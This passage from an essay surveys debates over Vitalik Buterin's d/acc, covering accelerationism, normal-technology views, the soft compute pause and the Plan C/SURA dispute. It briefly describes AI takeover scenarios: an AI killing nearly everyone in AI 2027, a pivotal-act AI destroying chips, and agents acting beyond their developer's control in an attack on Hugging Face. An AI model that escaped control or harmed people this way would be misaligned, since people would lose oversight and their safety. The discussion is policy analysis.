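Buterin added that governments also fear one another, so this distrust isn't only a libertarian concern. People might accept their own government as a world dictator, he said, but not a government picked at random from the major powers. This may explain why e/acc supporters could read a warning about superintelligence without seeing it as a case for giving the state control.

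Wiblin also raised a more cynical explanation, that both camps liked the essay because it took no side. On this reading, it told enthusiasts that technology is generally good and worriers that AI might be an exception, without saying which point should guide policy. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension. He thought he could achieve more by asking what people should build than by arguing over how fast AI should go. His timelines were very wide, with some probability on five years, some on 50 and some on 500, so he saw value in preparing for all of them. Even if superintelligence is only five years away, he said, the longer-term work answers the question, "if you're buying time, what do you buy time for?"

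The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because someone has to decide whether to train the next, more powerful model, and a list of useful things to build does not settle that. Buterin answered more directly two years later, when he debated the founder of e/acc.

### The case against the exception

Buterin and Verdon spoke in March 2026 on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. Among other subjects, they discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* summarizes Verdon as arguing that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or any technical safeguard can. It also attributes to e/acc the argument that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous people pull ahead.

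The same article describes two practical difficulties for Buterin's side. Blockchains can help people share decisions, but they do not change who owns the tens of thousands of specialized chips needed to train a leading model. Votes on blockchains can also take weeks, which is long enough for AI to change. Both are fair objections to relying on blockchains, but the scarcity of chips is a problem for Verdon too, because competition cannot spread power very far if only a handful of companies can afford to compete.

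Verdon's argument also addresses only one of Buterin's fears. Competition might prevent a single company or government from ruling everyone, but it would not make the AIs controllable. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence from turning against people, having several in different hands creates more chances for something to go wrong. Verdon can set this aside because he considers such a catastrophe almost impossible, so the disagreement about speed depends on whether AI is an exception among technologies.

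In the debate, Buterin said that he did not oppose AGI, but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. Coinlive reported that he thought a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. This answers the charge that he takes no side, since he would make a real sacrifice to slow AI down. He also wondered whether humanity can choose the eight-year path, partly conceding Verdon's point about less careful rivals. He still rejected the idea that computing power could speed up everything that matters, giving the example of an American city where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless.

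Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of both utopian and catastrophic predictions, raise a different objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took people and institutions a long time to absorb. They argue that progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption each happen at their own pace. A better model does not immediately change a hospital or a law court, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organizations to remain in control, with supervising AI becoming a growing share of human work.

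If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Buterin's comparison with a new species is misleading, because being better than people at many tasks would not by itself give an AI power over them. Rapid progress in AI methods does not refute this, since society may still adopt them slowly. Nor do AI's recent proofs in mathematics, because mathematical results don't require factories or regulatory approval. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their view, because the agents acted on the outside world without any institution having to adopt them, and the agents' developer did not have the control that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to keep.

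Their policy advice is still close to Buterin's. They want societies to become resilient enough to absorb accidents and misuse, and they warn against drastic measures that concentrate power to control a superintelligence that may never arrive. Most of Buterin's defences would suit them. He has also allowed that AI may turn out to be "only" as big as the internet, so he disagrees with them mainly about how much weight to give the possibility that it will be bigger.

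Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, objects to Buterin's exception for AI for another reason. He expects AI to transform the economy, but argues in an essay that its risks are not fundamentally unique. This claim is compatible with AI being powerful and spreading quickly, so evidence of rapid progress does not count against it. Barnett is directly challenging Buterin's decision to class AI apart from other technologies, since a danger can be very large without being new in kind.

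Barnett's claim is easier to accept for rule by a few, since Buterin himself compares that danger with what modern transport made possible. It is harder to accept for extinction, which leaves nobody to repair the damage. A contributor to the discussion of *The technology bucket error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of an abundant future could still say that AI fits the rule that technology is good. But the contributor thinks 10% is far too high, because the stakes are so great and because it would be harder to change course than with most other technologies. Buterin's argument can therefore hold even if AI's risks are not unique in every respect, as long as the risk of catastrophe is large enough and hard enough to reverse.

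In 2026, Buterin criticized accelerationists for undifferentiated work on AGI, meaning work to make AI more capable without regard to which capabilities people need. The Japanese report *Vitalik氏、AI共生時代のイーサリアム構想を更新*, from bitbank, says that he again proposed d/acc in place of disorderly acceleration. He suggested near-term projects such as checking code, making prediction markets more efficient and helping AI agents trade with one another. He had already told 80,000 Hours that e/acc supporters who want humanity to become superintelligent should work on brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. He said they should make these interfaces open source so that no company or government controls the hardware that reads people's minds. He prefers this to building "this alien organism that's completely separate from humanity".

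## Where Buterin parts from the AI safety camp, and how it answered

The AI safety camp already believed that AI differs from other technologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the camp debates, posted *My techno-optimism* there the day after it came out and wrote that a lot of it resonated with him, though he also had conflicting feelings. Buterin and the camp disagree mainly about what to do if AI is an exception, and about whom to trust with building it.

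### A world AI body and the pivotal act

Buterin thinks the default plan of many people who worry about AI leads to a minimal world government. One proposal is a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC, in which countries would develop the most powerful AI together. He expects that if the consortium built superintelligence, it would naturally become a world government in practice.

A longer-term idea is to build an AI that performs a single "pivotal act", changing the world so that humans stay in charge and defence becomes easier from then on. Yudkowsky has given the example of an AI that destroys the world's advanced AI chips so that nobody can build a more dangerous system.

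Both plans make sense to someone who thinks that one badly made superintelligence could kill everyone, because a single careful project gives fewer chances for a fatal mistake than many careless ones. Buterin's main practical objection is that people don't seem to trust anyone with that much power. His evidence is the polls of November 2023, in which he asked people on three platforms whether they would prefer a ten-year delay or a monopoly held by a company, a government or a multinational body. As Nielsen quotes him, delay won a majority in all nine cases, and in seven by at least two to one.

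Nielsen has some sympathy with this view but sees "a big selection effect" in the polls. Buterin's followers tend to want decentralized alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of centralized AI is unsurprising. Using three platforms doesn't remove the problem, since his followers probably answered on all of them. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what the public would accept.

The question also let respondents vote for a delay without choosing who would enforce it. Stopping every company and government from building advanced AI for ten years would take a far-reaching authority, perhaps one as powerful as the consortium Buterin fears. Buterin did not offer a detailed answer to this problem until 2025.

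### Merging with AI

Buterin also doubts that polytheistic AI would stay balanced, so he looks for a path that doesn't depend on a single ruler or on a balance between machines. He suggests that developers focus on tools that strengthen human thinking, leading eventually to brain-computer interfaces. If people want a future that is both superintelligent and human, he writes, some kind of merger between humans and machines seems "the most natural option".

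He also thinks it could make AI safer. If a person gives feedback at each step of a decision, people have less reason to leave high-level planning to the machine, and the machine is less likely to act against human values on its own.

Buterin admits that merging may be irreversible, that it could give powerful people further advantages, and that the devices would read and write to people's minds. Because of these dangers, he wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work. He also argues that the problems would be worse with superintelligent AIs that act independently of humans. He says a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, since some people can use ChatGPT and others can't.

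Nielsen is more pessimistic. He thinks technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. Anyone may legally modify an open-source browser, but very few people have the skill, and even fewer have the time and money. He describes himself as "stuck with what I'm given". This matters more as people's minds depend more on technology.

Nielsen considers the reply that a superintelligent AI could rewrite the browser for anyone who asked. He suspects that this would restore only part of the lost control, because saying exactly what you want is a difficult skill, as any film director knows. Coding agents have since weakened part of his objection, since people can now change software without being able to program, but they have done less to remove the difficulty of saying exactly what you want.

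Buterin's own argument that competition favours those who let machines decide also applies to people who merge with AI. If it is right, a merged person whose biological brain has to approve every step would lose to one whose machine part can act without approval, so people would have a reason to let the human part do less and less. Merging might therefore only delay the loss of control. It would also have to arrive in time, and brain implants need surgery and long medical trials, whereas developers can copy a new AI model as soon as they have trained it.

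### Whether defence can work against AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose early proposal for digital money influenced Bitcoin, worried that AI itself works against defence, decentralization and democracy. Buterin can hardly dismiss this, because he himself argues that AI could let a tiny elite watch a whole country and that the strongest AI may pull further ahead. If Dai is right, d/acc is an attempt to counteract the main effect of AI. Buterin could answer that this is why people need to push back, as Ethereum's developers did when one program came to dominate their network, although that program could not resist them.

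Commenters on LessWrong objected that harm can't be repaired afterwards if the first failure is fatal. Buterin makes the same point about extinction in his essay, so the objection applies more to his remedy than to his view of AI. Most defences improve through use. Engineers find holes in their software after an attack, and doctors learn about a disease from the first patients. Nobody could learn this way from a superintelligence that killed everyone on its first attempt.

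Nielsen raised a related concern in an update he added to his notes a day after publishing them. He describes a "governance feedback loop", in which people respond to a dangerous technology by finding ways to govern it, and respond more strongly when the threat is worse. He approves of d/acc as a way to strengthen this loop, but thinks it may fail against what he calls "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. Nobody can govern such a technology once the recipe is known, so the only sensible policy is not to discover it.

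No one knows whether any recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen says that d/acc is very sensible if they don't, and "a good start" if they do. Good defences could also make some recipes harmless. A virus that anyone could make at home, for example, would be much less dangerous if every building cleaned its air. But defenders can prepare only for the kinds of attack they can imagine. AI makes Nielsen's problem harder, because a system that greatly speeds up research may find recipes that would have taken people centuries to find, and may do so for anyone who has a copy.

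### Liability and the soft pause

The bluntest objection to d/acc was that it is too slow. Ventilating the world's buildings and rewriting its software could take decades, which would be too late if superintelligence arrives in five years. Buterin took this possibility seriously in his January 2025 follow-up essay, "d/acc: one year later". According to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*, he acknowledged that the first essay had contained only "vague appeals to avoid building risky forms of superintelligence". Bitcoinist quoted him as now writing that to avoid destruction or an irreversible trap, "we can't just accelerate the good".

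His first proposal was legal liability, which would make people pay for harm their AI causes. Coinlive reported that it would cover users, companies that deploy AI as a service, and developers who build it. This partly addresses Nielsen's complaint that the 2023 essay never explained how the market would reward safety, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Liability works badly for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

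Buterin's second proposal was a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computer hardware, which he would turn to only if he were convinced that liability was not enough. Windows Central quotes him as wanting the ability to cut available computing power worldwide by about 90–99% for one or two years during a critical period. He argued that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of less urgent work.

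A 90% cut would leave a tenth of the world's computing power, ten times as much as a 99% cut. If a company that needs one month to train a model lost computing power in proportion, the same training would take ten months after a 90% cut, so the company could finish it during a one-year pause. After a 99% cut, it would take a hundred months, or more than eight years. The 90% cut would therefore slow the leading companies, while the 99% cut would come close to stopping them, at least until someone found a more efficient method.

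In the strictest version of the plan, each industrial AI chip would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so the bodies could stop everyone but could not switch off only one country's chips. They would also have no superintelligence of their own. This is a better answer to the question of enforcement than the one in the polls, because a power that can only stop everyone is much less tempting to abuse than a monopoly on AI.

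It would still require the world's governments to agree, and to find any hidden chips. One reader called the plan naive without military enforcement, which they thought would never happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that the task was daunting but that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but a supporter of MAGIC could defend it the same way.

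In his 2023 essay, Buterin used the claim that AI is different to argue for extra care about what to build, though he began the essay "very uneasy" about slowing anything down. By 2025 he was using the same claim to support a much stronger measure, a plan to shut down most of a general-purpose technology, including its useful parts, for a year or more. This brought him closer to the people in the safety camp who want a pause, though they mostly wanted one soon and he wanted the power to impose one if needed.

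### Defence in the *AI 2027* scenario

In July 2025 Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if AI has cured most diseases by then, as the scenario also supposes, the world should be better at detecting and stopping an engineered virus.

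This is a fair criticism of the scenario's account of the weapons, but good defences protect people only if a hostile AI does not control them. In *AI 2027*, governments have by 2030 handed much of their economies and armed forces to the AI that attacks them. Buterin's answer is to keep defensive tools widely distributed, including AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them.

Buterin still thought that slower progress would be safer, and a month later he put the chance of a terrible outcome at 12%, higher than in 2024. He was no less worried about AI, but his argument changed what he thought people should do about it. If everyone is helpless against the strongest AI, the best hope is that good people build it first. But if defences can work, strengthening everyone else makes more sense, and the case for helping one trusted company win becomes weaker.

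### The dispute over Plan C

The same case appeared again in autumn 2026 in "Against SURA", a post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist known for his blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. Buterin had admired Alexander's writing since he was a teenager. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander uses the name for the view that safety-minded AI companies must stop work even if they expect their rivals to continue, that their safety-minded employees should resign whatever their role, and that safety-minded countries should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress.

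*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alexander's reasoning in terms of two plans. Alexander supports Plan A, a worldwide pause, which he thinks is best but unlikely. Plan C is for a world without a pause, and he expects many of the good outcomes to come from carrying it out well. That requires companies that take safety seriously to lead AI development. If those companies close or their most careful staff leave, the world loses its best chance under Plan C. Alexander thinks SURA would also make Plan A less likely.

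The economics writer Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety measures take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead over at least the companies at the back. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, the automation start-up that Barnett co-founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of his sponsor.

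Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*. As he describes Plan C, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They use the pause to make one AI as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Buterin compares this with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to win the race. He finds the tone of Alexander's version wise and carefully considered, but says that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing".

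Buterin builds his objection on one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people, while logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, it favours whoever is right. He thinks Plan C is symmetric, since any group convinced of its own goodness can use it to justify racing. EconoTimes reported his prediction that if several groups did so, each could come to see the others' faster work or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the plan could start the reckless race it was meant to avoid.

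Buterin also doubts the plan's assumptions that people can align superintelligence and that the leading company will keep control under intense pressure. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also doubts rival laboratories would cooperate once one had pulled ahead. Even if they did, he sees no enforceable promise to share the benefits with people in other countries.

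"Exactly the same thing" is too strong, because a company following Plan C intends to stop at the dangerous point, unlike a company that only wants to win. But outsiders cannot see intentions, and both companies behave in much the same way until that point. A rival government would have to decide how to respond long before it learned which kind of company it was facing.

Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He said he had never argued that the better side should surrender if bargaining failed. He thinks countries should try very hard to avoid war, but he would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

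*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its competitor is building one and its own people are more upstanding.

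The two sets of analogies differ on whether the better side's weapon endangers the side that builds it. Ukraine's army does not become more likely to destroy Ukraine as it gets stronger, but a company that builds a superintelligence it cannot control might kill everyone, including itself. Alexander's comparisons are therefore better if a careful company can probably align its AI. If it probably can't, being ahead only means causing the disaster first. Both men accept that AI is different, but their dispute also depends on how much a builder's care reduces the risk.

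Some critics think Alexander set up the choice too narrowly. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training more capable models but start again if nobody follows. The company would move its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them, so it would lose less than Alexander fears. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander about planning for a world without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects, without being certain, that reasonable versions of SURA would help on balance even in that world.

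Plan C also needs a lead long enough to allow time for safety work. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is following a similar plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. The pseudonymous author thinks that once that lead is gone, the company would have to finish building superintelligence and gamble on a pivotal act. If the estimate is right, Decker's argument for staying in front is much weaker, because a month allows very little alignment research. The author acknowledges that this is one of the few fully worked-out plans anyone has.

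Buterin has therefore returned to his 2023 objection, but now applies it to a company instead of the world AI body. He relies less on the claim that AI is a new kind of mind, and opposes Plan C whether or not AI is more than another industrial revolution. If AI is "only" that, his objection is that a few people in one country would control something everyone needs, and if it is more, that those people would be racing towards something that could destroy the world.

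His alternatives are less definite than his criticism. EconoTimes reported that he would spread defensive AI tools widely, and that he sees several options for worried employees, including resigning publicly, leaving quietly, or doing work purely for social benefit. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights (its trained parameters) between several jurisdictions, so that no organization held the whole model.

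The sandbox fits badly with his support for open-weight models, because nobody can divide up a model that anyone can download. The essay's outline suggests an explanation. In the last part, he considers how he would approach AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights. He would then accept international control of AI, as long as several parties had to agree before anyone could use it. His support for open weights looks harder to reconcile with the soft pause. A cut in computing power could stop companies from training new models, but people would still have those they had already downloaded, and small models can run on hardware that the pause would not cover.
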